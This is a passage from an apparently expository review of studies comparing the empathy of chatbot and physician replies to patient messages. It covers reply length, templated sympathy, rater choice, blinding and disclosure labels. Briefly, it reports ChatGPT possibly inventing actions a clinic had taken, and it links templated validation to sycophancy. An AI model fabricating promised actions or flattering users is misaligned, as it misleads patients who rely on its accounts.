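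Matching the average word counts also doesn't match the lengths of individual replies. The physicians' word counts varied widely (the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of at least 80 words), while the chatbots' hardly varied. A few long replies can pull up an average, so ChatGPT's reply was probably longer than the physician's on most questions. Claude is also an exception to the idea that length doesn't matter for models, since its longer replies tended to score higher on empathy.

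Soroudi and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ten questions about breast reconstruction twice, once freely and once briefly. According to Howcroft and colleagues, the chatbot replies as a whole scored higher on empathy than the clinicians', but the brief ones alone did not differ significantly from them (P = 0.125). This is the best support for the view that ChatGPT scores higher because it writes more, but it is weak. With only ten questions, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. An earlier conference abstract by Soroudi and the same team also reports that the brief replies did score significantly higher than the clinicians'. However, the abstract gives the same averages, 2.875 against 2.013, for the brief replies and for all the chatbot replies, which looks like a copying error.

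Length seems to explain roughly a quarter to a half of the gap in the studies that allow an estimate. But in one comparison, described below, two models scored higher than people who had written considerably more.

Length may also not be contamination at all. A writer needs some words to acknowledge a fear, and a controlled comparison that removes those words may remove empathy along with padding. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also found that length predicted ratings of compassion, and simply recommends thorough replies. Readers may also take length as a sign of effort, so a blinded rater may give ChatGPT the credit that Anat Perry would reserve for people.

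### What the extra words contain

*Empathy AI in healthcare* also reports that high-scoring replies tend to mention actions the writer will take. In the complaints study, for example, a patient had complained about a rude member of staff at a clinic, and ChatGPT replied that the clinic manager had already counselled the staff member and that her behaviour would feature in her annual review. The prompt that Yong and colleagues published mentions neither step. The officer's letter describes both, so perhaps the researchers gave ChatGPT more information than they mention. If they didn't, ChatGPT made the steps up and happened to be right. The raters had no way to tell whether it had made them up, and a promise of action presumably raises an empathy score whether or not anyone has acted.

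Burns and colleagues compared the emotional wording of 100 physicians' replies from a telehealth site with that of ChatGPT's and Gemini's replies to the same questions. Two coders classified each sentence as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions. Neutral was the most common category in almost every reply from all three sources. Compassion was the second most common in 80 of ChatGPT's replies, 57 of the physicians' and 51 of Gemini's. Gemini expressed fear more often than the physicians did, typically by warning that something could be dangerous, and ChatGPT expressed hope less often than the physicians did.

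Burns and colleagues conclude that physicians, ChatGPT and Gemini devoted broadly similar shares of their replies to compassion, but that its quality differed. The claim of similar shares is safer for Gemini than for ChatGPT, whose count looks clearly higher. Physicians wrote things like "I understand your concern" and "I hope this helps," while ChatGPT and Gemini were more specific about the feeling, as in "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated." The replies also differed in length. Physicians averaged 194 words, ChatGPT 477 and Gemini 889, so at equal shares a patient would read more than twice as much compassion from ChatGPT and more than four times as much from Gemini. Nobody rated these replies for empathy, so the study can't establish whether phrasing or quantity would have mattered more.

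Emotional tone may also matter. *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a September 2026 summary from the Center to Advance Palliative Care, describes a study in which people with cancer preferred AI-generated empathic statements to those of palliative care physicians. The study identified positive language as a possible reason.

### A template for sympathy

Burns and colleagues noticed that the chatbots' replies were rather formulaic, opening with an emotional statement about the person's situation and closing with a summary and another emotional appeal. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) worked out the formula in detail in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*.

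One study collected 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support with relationships, work, travel or mental health. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field replied as if to a close friend, and three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) replied to the same posts. Raters who didn't know who wrote each reply gave the people's replies an average of 3.71 out of 5 for empathy and the models' between 4.14 and 4.20. Llama and Qwen scored higher than the people even though their replies averaged 147 and 166 words, compared with 234 for the people's, which suggests that raters weren't mostly rewarding length.

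Three coders then marked where each reply used any of ten tactics. The models relied heavily on a few of them. All three paraphrased what the person had said in at least 97% of replies and validated the person's feelings in at least 90%. They also used the tactics in a predictable order. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the start of a typical reply with a regular expression, a notation programmers use for patterns in text:

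X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

Each letter stands for a tactic. X is an emotional expression such as "I'm so sorry", P is paraphrasing, V is validation, E is encouragement about the person's abilities, A is advice and I is information. A question mark makes an item optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the tactics in the brackets, in any order. The full template adds two more rounds of comfort, each followed by more advice or information.

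The template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human replies. Because the researchers had built the template from these replies, they tested it again on 1,000 new posts with newer versions of the models. This time an automated classifier did the coding, and the human replies were top-rated Reddit comments of at least 100 words. The template fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the comments. When it fitted a model's reply, it covered most of that reply.

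The template is fairly loose, but it leaves out questions, offers of help and talking about oneself, which explains much of the contrast with people. A reply that begins "The same thing happened to me last year" doesn't fit the template, and 68% of the Reddit comments included something similar. The models in the first study never talked about themselves this way, and they would have had to invent the experience to do so.

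A ChatGPT reply that Ruben and colleagues print in full shows the formula's appeal and its limits. A 28-year-old who might have an untreated narrowing of the aorta had read that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average. ChatGPT wrote that it was sorry to hear about the symptoms, restated the worry, called the anxiety understandable, explained the condition, and recommended a cardiologist and possibly a mental health professional, but it never mentioned the figure of 35. The physician's prose was clumsier, but he or she told the patient "YOU are not a statistic" and explained that the figure described people who never get treatment.

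Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that a model that responds the same way to every situation must be ignoring something about the situation. They connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong, because a model that validates everyone will also validate people whose beliefs need questioning.

The title of Gueorguieva and colleagues' paper joins two findings, that people like the models' replies and that the replies follow a template. They suggest that people like the replies because of the template, but they call the study descriptive. One could test this by comparing the scores of the 40% of human replies that fit the template with those of the other 60%. If the replies that fit don't score higher, the models' advantage must come from something else, such as more fluent sentences.

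### The same sympathy again

Each of Ruben's participants read one reply, but a patient who uses a clinic's messaging system for years might read fifty. Gueorguieva and colleagues predict that the pattern "will become noticeable after multiple interactions", though they didn't measure this. Ruben and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's phrases may have scored well because patients rarely hear them from doctors. If so, the advantage should shrink as the phrases become common. They also worry that a patient who gets warm messages from a doctor who is brusque in person may think less of both.

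The existing studies contain some evidence that people don't tire of the formula within an hour or two of reading. The five raters in the 2023 study judged 117 pairs each on average and still usually preferred ChatGPT. If Chen and colleagues divided the work evenly, each specialist read about 300 chatbot replies. In the complaints study, every participant read 19 replies by ChatGPT, and its median empathy score was 7 for the first complaint and 8 for the last, with no dip in between, assuming the questionnaire presented the complaints in numbered order.

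But those raters read each of ChatGPT's letters alongside an officer's curt one, which would have reminded them of the contrast every time. They were also reading sympathy for other people's troubles. A patient whose fourth message about the same pain gets a fourth "I'm sorry to hear that" has no curt letter to compare it with, and may start to wonder whether any of the messages have registered. A model with a record of the earlier messages could vary its replies or mention what happened last time, but Gueorguieva and colleagues note that they didn't test that kind of memory. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to send templated and varied replies to the same patients over several months and ask for a rating after each one.

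## Who gives the ratings

Researchers have rarely asked patients to rate replies to their own messages. Every rater in the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed judged replies to someone else's question. The raters included clinicians, medical students, members of the public, and people who had the illness in question.

Clinicians can judge whether advice is correct and safe, but they are less able to judge how it reads to someone who doesn't know the terms, and they may compare it with what their colleagues usually write. Students and people paid to do small tasks online are easy to recruit in large numbers and can tell whether a reply is clear and friendly, but they tend to be younger or better educated than patients. People with the recipient's illness know what is frightening about it, but they may be thinking of their own case when they rate someone else's. Only the recipient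 knows what she was worried about and whether the reply made her feel understood, but she usually sees just one reply and may not be able to tell whether its advice is safe.

That last problem showed up in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, in which 64 patients and 15 specialists rated the same replies from a German website. The two groups agreed about empathy: ChatGPT's lead over the website's experts was 1.48 points among the patients and 1.42 among the specialists. But at least one specialist flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 replies as potentially harmful, and the patients rated those replies as highly as the others. Spotting the danger sometimes took specialist knowledge, such as that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer. (The specialists flagged the human experts' replies more often, so this is no argument for preferring those.)

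The specialists rated the flagged replies as less correct, less useful and slightly less empathic, so their empathy scores may partly reflect what they thought of the medical content.

### Imagining being the patient

Researchers who study consultations often use analogue patients, observers who rate an exchange while imagining being the patient. The exchange can be recorded or written, according to *Analogue Patients* by Smets, Hillen and colleagues. The method allows experiments that would be unethical in a clinic, such as assigning people at random to a doctor who delivers a cancer diagnosis coldly. It also lets many people rate the same consultation, whereas a real one has only one patient.

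In *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (2012), van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues reviewed 34 studies in which analogue patients watched consultations on video. They concluded that these viewers' perceptions largely overlapped with those of real patients, but most of the evidence was indirect. Separate studies had found that both groups generally like warm doctors who attend to the patient's perspective, but none of the 34 had the viewers and the filmed patients rate the same consultations on the same measure.

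Two of the studies came close by comparing viewers' impressions of silent clips with the filmed patients' satisfaction. One found a positive relationship. The other, which used 12 students and 20-second clips, found none, and van Vliet and colleagues suggest that the students may have been too young to share the older patients' preferences.

Danielle Blanch-Hartigan, Judith Hall and colleagues then compared patients' and viewers' satisfaction directly, using 46 videotaped consultations and 216 viewers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the patients' satisfaction averaged 5.8 and the viewers' averaged 4.0, as van Vliet and colleagues report. The two sets of scores were correlated, so the viewers had some idea which consultations had pleased patients more, but they greatly underestimated how pleased the patients were.

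Analogue patients give lower scores than real patients, which Van Vliet and colleagues count as an advantage. Across 20 studies, analogue patients' ratings averaged 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 80 for real patients' satisfaction in an older meta-analysis. Lower scores avoid the bunching near the top seen with CARE and the JSPPPE, and real patients may give full marks because they depend on the doctor or want to be polite. This is a good reason to use analogue patients to compare two styles of communication, but not to measure how empathic real patients think their doctors are, because real patients' high ratings may be sincere.

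Observers and patients may also want different things. In one of the reviewed studies, 259 lay people watched medical students respond to worried patients, and they most appreciated responses that left the patient room to say more. Yet in the real consultations described earlier, explicit replies that closed the subject were associated with high ratings from patients. Analogue patients also disliked doctors exchanging a lot of information when delivering bad news, while real patients mostly value information, though Van Vliet and colleagues point out that patients often complain of getting too much of it during such conversations. These comparisons are only suggestive, because they are between studies that asked different questions. A difference is still plausible, since observers don't have to act on the diagnosis.

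Whether raters have had the illness seems to matter less than one might expect. Visser (2016) noted that earlier tests of the method had not separated patients from healthy people. But in a study of a breast cancer consultation, 123 survivors and 87 healthy women perceived the doctor similarly. *Video-based communication assessment for weight management counseling training in medical residents* cites later data in which ratings from people with cancer or obesity correlated highly with ratings from people without the condition. One group could still have given consistently lower scores, but the high correlation suggests that researchers don't always need to recruit people with the condition.

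It is unclear whether any of this applies to written replies. A viewer of a videotaped consultation can see the patient's fear and how she reacts to the doctor, which probably makes it easier to imagine being her. A rater of forum replies has only a paragraph by a stranger. But the stranger also received only text, so neither of them had a tone of voice or facial expression to judge the reply by. Observers' ratings might therefore match recipients' ratings more closely for written replies than for video. Researchers could test this by asking people who post questions to rate the replies they get and asking observers to rate the same replies, but none of the 15 studies did.

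The 2023 panel was further removed from the patient's position, since its members rated as clinicians. They put ChatGPT 1.50 points ahead. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, co-written by Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, raters who imagined being the patient put it 1.02 points ahead, but that experiment also used a different sample of replies, and its raters were told something different about the source.

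### When oncologists and patients disagree

The choice of rater mattered most in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, the 2025 study of messages from people with cancer. Seventeen Chinese oncologists supplied 4,257 records of text consultations with new and existing patients. The researchers collected GPT-4's replies to the patients' messages and divided the records into patient education, such as explaining a symptom or a scan, and medical decision-making, such as choosing a treatment.

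Three other oncologists and 20 patients being treated for cancer then rated the replies without being told who wrote them. The patients had all exchanged messages with oncologists before, but they had not written the messages in the study, so they too were observers. The table gives average empathy scores on a scale of 1 to 5, calculated from the published distributions.

| Type of message | Raters | Physicians' replies | Chatbot's replies |
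|---|---|---|---|
| Patient education | Oncologists | 2.48 | 4.01 |
| Patient education | Patients | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Medical decision-making | Oncologists | 3.13 | 3.43 |
| Medical decision-making | Patients | 3.94 | 2.56 |

For education messages, the oncologists rated the chatbot about 1.5 points higher than the physicians, the same gap as in the 2023 study. The patients rated the same replies almost equally, with equal medians and a distribution that slightly favoured the physicians (P = 0.04). For decisions about treatment, the patients rated the physicians about 1.4 points higher than the chatbot, with medians of 4 and 2, while the oncologists still slightly preferred the chatbot.

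The ratings may have differed because the oncologists were looking for sympathetic language, while the patients were judging whether the reply helped. On treatment decisions, the patients also found the chatbot's replies less complete and less trustworthy, rating 51% of them at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the physicians'. Medical errors can't be the main reason, because the oncologists judged 97% of the chatbot's replies fully accurate, against 98% of the physicians'. Perhaps a patient who asks which treatment to have, and gets a balanced list of options, feels that nobody has taken responsibility for her question. A halo effect could then lower the empathy score as well.

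The design may also have put the chatbot at a disadvantage. The researchers entered each patient's messages in order but left out the physician's. If a physician had asked about side effects and the patient answered "only in the mornings", the chatbot had to respond without having seen the question, and its reply could easily seem inattentive. This would matter more in longer exchanges, and discussions of treatment may well have been longer.

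By contrast, people with cancer found the chatbots' replies more empathic than the physicians' in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025). David Chen, who led the 2024 study of cancer questions from Reddit, had told The Hospitalist that his team planned to have patients rate the same replies that physicians had rated.

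So having cancer doesn't by itself make people prefer a doctor's reply. The two studies differ in the replies that patients compared. Unlike the Reddit volunteers, the Chinese oncologists were doing their ordinary work and knew some of the patients. That difference could explain why patients liked the oncologists' replies more, but not why three other oncologists disagreed with patients about the same replies.

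### What an average hides

Raters from the same profession can also disagree. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* (Robinson, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), four urologists and two versions of GPT-4 each answered 20 common questions about an enlarged prostate. Two other urologists rated all 120 replies. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.34 for completeness and 0.18 for accuracy. For empathy it was 0.04, hardly better than chance.

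The two groups of raters gave similar average scores for empathy. The two urologists gave the chatbots 3.2 out of 5 and their colleagues 2.4. Five men aged 56 to 82 with no medical background gave the chatbots 3.0 and the doctors 2.1. The chatbots therefore led by 0.8 points among the urologists and 0.9 among the men.

These results are compatible, because the chatbots' lead is small relative to the spread of individual scores. Suppose that both urologists preferred the chatbots by 0.8 points on average but agreed about nothing else. A third of the replies were by chatbots, so the shared preference would contribute a variance of

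(1/3) × (2/3) × 0.8² ≈ 0.14

The total variance of the scores was about 1.4, so the two urologists' ratings would correlate at about 0.1 (0.14 / 1.4). They could agree that chatbots are generally warmer while disagreeing about nearly every individual reply. Kappa also falls if one rater is harsher than the other, even when both rank the replies in the same order.

Averaging across raters makes scores more consistent, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If the scores of any two raters correlate at r, the average of k raters would correlate with the average of another k similar raters at

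kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.04, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.11, and reaching 0.8 would take 96 raters. Robinson and colleagues could compare chatbots with doctors in general using two urologists as raters, because they averaged 240 ratings. But a clinic could not rely on the same two urologists to choose the more empathic of two drafts.

Averaging can also hide important disagreements between raters. In the study of cancer messages, two patients rated each reply and the researchers averaged their scores. A reply rated 5 by one patient and 1 by the other therefore got the same score as a reply both rated 3. The oncologists on the medical panel discussed their differences until they reached a consensus, so the results don't show where they initially disagreed.

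For education messages, the physicians' and the chatbot's overall averages were almost equal because the physicians' best and worst replies roughly cancelled out. The patients rated 27% of the physicians' replies as excellent for empathy, compared with 16% of the chatbot's, but they also rated 16% of the physicians' replies as poor or only fair, compared with 8% of the chatbot's. On this evidence, a hospital that mainly wants to avoid upsetting people might prefer the chatbot, whereas a patient hoping for an exceptionally kind reply would have a better chance with a physician.

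Adding more raters of the same kind can't correct a bias they share. To learn what patients think, researchers need ratings from patients, preferably the ones who asked the questions.

### Ratings from the recipients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) collected such ratings for Google's AMIE. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care practice described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat before seeing the doctor. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. Of the 98 who went on to their appointments, 89 had completed a survey right after the chat.

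These patients were recipients in the full sense, since they had real complaints and AMIE was replying to them. Most rated its empathy favourably or very favourably, and many of the 20 interviewed called it empathetic and said they had felt understood.

Eight internists also assessed the transcripts, with three rating each conversation. Their form asked how empathic "the AI" was, so they knew they were rating an AI. Their median score for AMIE's empathy was the highest possible in 92 of the 98 conversations. The patients rated AMIE lower than the internists did on empathy and on the three other qualities both groups assessed: addressing the patient's concerns, understanding them, and looking after the patient's welfare.

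The researchers suggest that the physicians may have been impressed because they know how often doctors miss parts of a patient's history or interrupt within seconds. A patient is more likely to ask whether AMIE understood her problem. Using the middle score also hides some disagreement, since a conversation with two top marks and one very low mark is recorded as a top mark.

The study had no comparison group. Nobody took patients' histories through the same chat window in AMIE's place. The survey after the appointment covered the visit's efficiency and attitudes to AI, but not the doctor's empathy, so we can't tell whether these patients found AMIE more or less empathic than their doctors. Asking the same empathy question in both surveys would have allowed at least a rough comparison, although the doctors would have had the advantage of meeting patients in person or on video.

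Several features of the study could have raised the patients' ratings. The patients had volunteered to talk to an AI system and received $25 or, later, $50. They knew a physician was watching the chat, and this physician discussed it with them before they filled in the survey. The study also excluded people whose main complaint was about mental health, for whom a lack of empathy might have mattered most.

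The recipients in Boston gave lower ratings than the observers did, whereas the patients in the videotaped consultations gave much higher ones. This may be partly because the two studies used different kinds of observers. But patients may also rate doctors they know and depend on generously, and see no reason to do the same for a chatbot. If so, studies with observers exaggerate the chatbot's advantage over a patient's own doctor.

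The gap between 5.8 and 4.0 on the six-point satisfaction scale is 36% of the scale's range, equivalent to 1.44 points on a five-point scale. Adding that much to the physicians' scores in the 2023 study would almost eliminate ChatGPT's lead of 1.50 points. The people on Reddit had no relationship with the physicians who answered them, so this doesn't estimate how they would have rated the answers. But it suggests that when a patient writes to a doctor she has seen for years, who rates the reply could affect its score as much as who wrote it.

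Recipients may also not want empathy from a chatbot. In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* (2025), an interview study, survivors of breast or prostate cancer tried chatbots for health information. Some found the chatbots cold and preferred professionals for that reason, but several said they didn't want empathetic replies from a chatbot at all. A survivor who wanted only the facts could rate a sympathetic reply 5 out of 5 for empathy and still wish it had been shorter.

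## Blinded raters and recipients who know the source

Blinding raters to who wrote a reply prevents them from marking it down because they dislike chatbots or up because they are excited about them. The 2023 study needed blinding because its raters were clinicians comparing a chatbot's replies with those of other clinicians.

But blinding also hides the source, which people normally know when they use a chatbot. In a drug trial this is no loss, because researchers want to know what the drug does apart from what patients expect of it. With a message, the recipient often cares about who sent it as well as what it says. Suppose a dental practice has software that sends every patient a birthday greeting. A blinded panel might correctly rate the wording as warm as that of a card from an old friend, but few patients would be as pleased to get the greeting as the card.

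So how good a text is and how people will receive it from a particular sender are separate questions, and a blinded study answers only the one about the text. Answering the other takes an experiment that varies both the text and the source label, meaning what researchers tell readers about who wrote it. Let T be the number of points by which people rate the model's text above the human text when both carry the same label. Let L be the number of points that a text loses when the label says a model wrote it. If the label costs both kinds of text the same amount, then

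model's lead with true labels = T − L

A blinded study estimates T. The model keeps its lead after disclosure only if T is larger than L.

### Whether raters can spot the model

Ayers and colleagues deleted ChatGPT's references to itself as an AI but left the length and style of its replies alone. A rater who realised that ChatGPT had written the long, courteous reply in one pair could have recognised its replies in most of the others.

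Repetition makes it easier for blinded raters to recognise AI replies. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, reply to people's accounts of difficult situations. cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reanalyses their public data, prints ten of the replies. Eight open with "That sounds like a very" difficult, stressful or frustrating situation, sometimes after a "Wow", and seven tell the person what they deserve, such as happiness, peace or respect. Two end with an emoji. A panel that read a hundred of these replies would notice the pattern, whereas each participant in the experiment read only one.

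Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess the source of a reply. In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, 30 people rated replies by ChatGPT, Claude and health professionals to nine imagined scenarios. After each scenario, they saw two of the replies again, one by a professional and one by a chatbot, and picked the one they thought was AI-generated. The majority was right in six scenarios and wrong in three.

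The raters were best at telling the human reply from Claude's in a scenario about postponing a trip because a relative was ill. Claude offered food, medicine and company, and told the relative not to worry about the trip. In the human reply, the writer had been there before and "was only going to please Jack". A stray name and a slightly ungracious admission are good signs of a human author. The raters did worst on a scenario about a professor with a confused student, where 70% took the human reply for the AI's. The human wrote "I think that you are struggling with this concept" and offered to recommend some papers, while Claude asked which parts were unclear. Perhaps the raters expected AI to sound stiff, but with so few people and scenarios, one lopsided result could be luck.

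More than 60% of participants identified the AI in the four scenarios where the chatbots had their largest leads for compassion. The article concludes from this that people are comfortable with AI-generated text. That may be true, but the same features could both raise a reply's compassion score and reveal that a chatbot wrote it. For example, a long reply with several offers of help seems both compassionate and typical of a chatbot.

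If raters in the blinded studies often guessed correctly which responses a model wrote, the direction of the error depends on their attitudes toward AI. Raters who mark down what they think a model wrote would have made ChatGPT's lead look smaller than it was, while enthusiasts would have made it look larger. Clinicians who chose to take part in a study of ChatGPT in early 2023 may well have included some enthusiasts.

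### Experiments that vary the text and the label

Yin and colleagues' experiment is especially useful because the raters were the recipients. The researchers asked people online to describe aloud a complicated situation they were dealing with, and 501 gave usable accounts. Either Bing Chat or another participant was then instructed to write a reply that would make the person feel understood. The researchers matched Bing Chat's replies to the typical length of the human ones. Later, 456 of the original participants returned to read the reply to their own account. The researchers told some of them that a person had written it and others that Bing Chat had, regardless of the actual source.

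People rated how heard the reply made them feel, using six items such as feeling understood and affirmed, on a scale from 1 to 7. In cjleelab's reanalysis, Bing Chat's replies averaged 5.74 and the human replies 5.17. Replies labeled as human averaged 5.81 and those labeled as AI 5.13. The AI label therefore lowered ratings slightly more (0.68 points) than Bing Chat's text raised them (0.57). Wakslak said in a USC press release (2024) that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, likewise report that when the labels were true, Yin's participants felt equally heard by Bing Chat and by people. However, each of the four groups had only about 114 people, so it would be hard to rule out a lead of a third of a point either way.

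Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues ran the best experiment on patients' messages to their doctors, published as *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025). In late 2023 they surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Each member received up to three imagined exchanges, about a lost prescription, nausea from an antibiotic, and a mass on a lung scan. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 wrote each reply, which came with a statement that a doctor had written it, a statement that software had helped, or no statement.

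GPT-3.5's text raised agreement with "I feel cared for during this interaction" by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and disclosing the use of software lowered it by 0.19. The text raised satisfaction by 0.30 points, and disclosure lowered it by 0.13. Disclosure therefore removed less than half of each gain. When people read that software had helped, 78% were satisfied with the exchange, compared with 82% when they read that the doctor had written the message alone.

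Two details of the design limit what this says about portals in general. There were only three pairs of replies, so the size of the text effect depends heavily on how those three physicians' replies happened to read. The physician's answer about the lost prescription was "Sure, will send it over now." GPT-3.5 apologised for the inconvenience, promised to resend the prescription, suggested checking with the pharmacy, and praised the patient's diligence. It's perhaps surprising that the gap wasn't larger. (A patient who only wants her metformin may prefer six words.)

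The disclosure was also gentle: according to the supplement by Cavalier and colleagues, it said the message "was created with the help of text generation software" and that the doctor had checked it for accuracy. Every message ended with the doctor's name. This resembles what a clinic would send if its doctors used a model for drafts, but the experiment can't show how patients would react to a message that no doctor had seen.

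Satisfaction was no lower when replies had no authorship statement than when a statement named the doctor as sole author. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless someone tells them otherwise. If so, blinded ratings still reflect beliefs about the source. Unless raters know that half the replies are a chatbot's, as in some studies, a model's text gets roughly the rating it would get if people believed a person had written it.

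### When the model's lead survives

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked participants to rate advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. People and GPT-4 had written the advice for an earlier project, with instructions to sound human, and the researchers used the 50 most human-sounding texts from each. Each participant saw five texts, all with the same source label, and rated them from 1 to 5. The second experiment repeated the label on every page, next to an icon of a person or a robot.

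The table combines the label experiments of Yin, Cavalier and Festor. For Festor it uses the second experiment.

| What people rated | Scale | Text effect (T) | Label effect (L) | Lead left (T − L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own situation: reply was accurate | 1–7 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Own situation: felt heard | 1–7 | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.11 |
| Own situation: felt connected to the responder | 1–7 | 0.64 | 0.93 | −0.29 |
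| Patient portal: satisfied | 1–5 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Patient portal: felt cared for | 1–5 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Relationship advice: satisfied | 1–5 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The subtraction is reasonable because none of the three teams found a significant interaction between text and label on these ratings. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, the model's responses also still scored higher when labeled.

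The label seems to matter most when the question is about the relationship. Telling people that Bing Chat wrote a reply lowered their ratings of its accuracy by 0.32 points and of their feeling of connection by 0.93. Festor and colleagues found something similar. GPT-4's texts scored better on whether the author seemed to detect the other person's emotional state, under either label. They had no advantage on whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations, and the AI label lowered that rating by 0.33 points.

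Two papers that varied only the stated author of a text found that people rated it as less empathic when they thought an AI had written it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27) in empathy ratings of medical advice. People also rated the advice they attributed to AI as less reliable, but just as easy to understand. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. People who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring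 about them. It seems natural to discount "I feel your pain" more than "you sound worried" after learning that a program wrote it.

These penalties would not have reversed the most famous result. Yin's penalty for feeling heard would be about 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and ChatGPT led by 1.50 points in the 2023 study. Disclosure could matter more in the studies with more careful human replies. If it lowered the chatbot's ratings by even 0.3 points, the chatbot's lead in the autism study would shrink from 0.5 points to about 0.2, and it would fall behind the oncologists in cancer patients' ratings of education messages. This is a rough calculation because the penalties come from studies of other texts and other people.

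Festor and colleagues warn that people in acute need, such as those in palliative care, might be more reluctant to accept artificial empathy. The portal experiment gives this little support, because the seriousness of the message made no significant difference to the label effect. But its participants only imagined having a mass in their lungs, so they may not have reacted as people in acute need would.

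### A doctor's name on a model's draft

Many clinics would rather have a doctor check a model's draft than let the model answer alone. However, Reis and colleagues found that advice people attributed to a human working with an AI scored as low for empathy as advice they attributed to an AI alone (d = 0.26 below human advice). In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people also found a reply less empathic when they suspected, without any prompting, that an AI had helped its supposed human author.

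A clinic might try to reassure patients by wording its disclosure carefully. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their participants to rank five disclosure statements by how comfortable each made them with the doctor's use of automated tools. The statement that most often came first, with 33%, said that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". Only one statement used the words "artificial intelligence", and 9% ranked it first while 35% ranked it last. Patients' comfort is a poor guide to wording, because the most popular statement credits the doctor with writing a message that software may have drafted almost entirely.

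Cavalier and colleagues argue that clinics should consider more than satisfaction, since patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from. The 0.13-point drop in satisfaction they found is a weak reason to hide the source from patients.

### Choosing a person and rating the model higher

In label experiments, researchers assign people a reply. Outside the laboratory, people often choose whom to turn to, and those who choose a person may never find out how good the model's reply would have been. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose and gave them true labels throughout.

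In three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale. In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. The researchers then obtained replies to up to two of each person's situations, one from each source the person had chosen, and most participants returned to rate them.

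| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Five research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Crisis responders and highly rated online writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | A different online participant for each person | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The first study measured the lead in overall quality, and the others measured it in empathy. In all four studies the lead remained when people were told who or what had written each reply, but it shrank by more than three-quarters when the human replies came from people skilled at writing them. The research assistants had each written 40 replies, two for every situation, and may have run out of things to say.

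Participants rated a source only when they had chosen it, which complicates the comparison. Someone might choose the AI for a sprained ankle and a human for a bereavement, and then rate replies to two very different problems. People who never chose the AI never rated it, and they are probably the ones who would have liked it least. Yin's random assignment avoids both problems, and the AI's lead disappeared in that study.

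The preference for humans is mild. In the first study, 61% of participants chose the human more often than the AI, 25% chose the AI more often, and the rest split evenly. Curiosity may have moved the figures closer to 50%, since participants had 20 choices to make and little reason not to try both decks. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* describes a stronger preference in the studies by Rubin and colleagues, where participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot's was available immediately.

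People can rate an AI's replies higher and still prefer a human's without being confused, though Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox. A parent may keep a child's clumsy drawing on the fridge and agree that the print in the hall is better art. Participants mostly rated the reply itself and how comforting it was. The AI did not reliably beat the best human replies on authenticity or on feeling connected to the responder, and people may have chosen a human for those qualities. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that the preference may also have little to do with empathy, since people avoid advice from algorithms on many other subjects.

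Their results for effort complicate Perry's argument that empathy matters because it takes effort. Participants rated a reply as more empathic when they thought it had taken more effort, and the link was stronger for human replies. In the second study, one extra point of perceived effort was associated with an empathy rating 1.00 points higher for a human reply and 0.59 points higher for an AI reply. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, even though they knew it was an AI. They may have answered as if a person had written the text, because the question makes little sense otherwise.

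### Whether familiarity will remove the penalty

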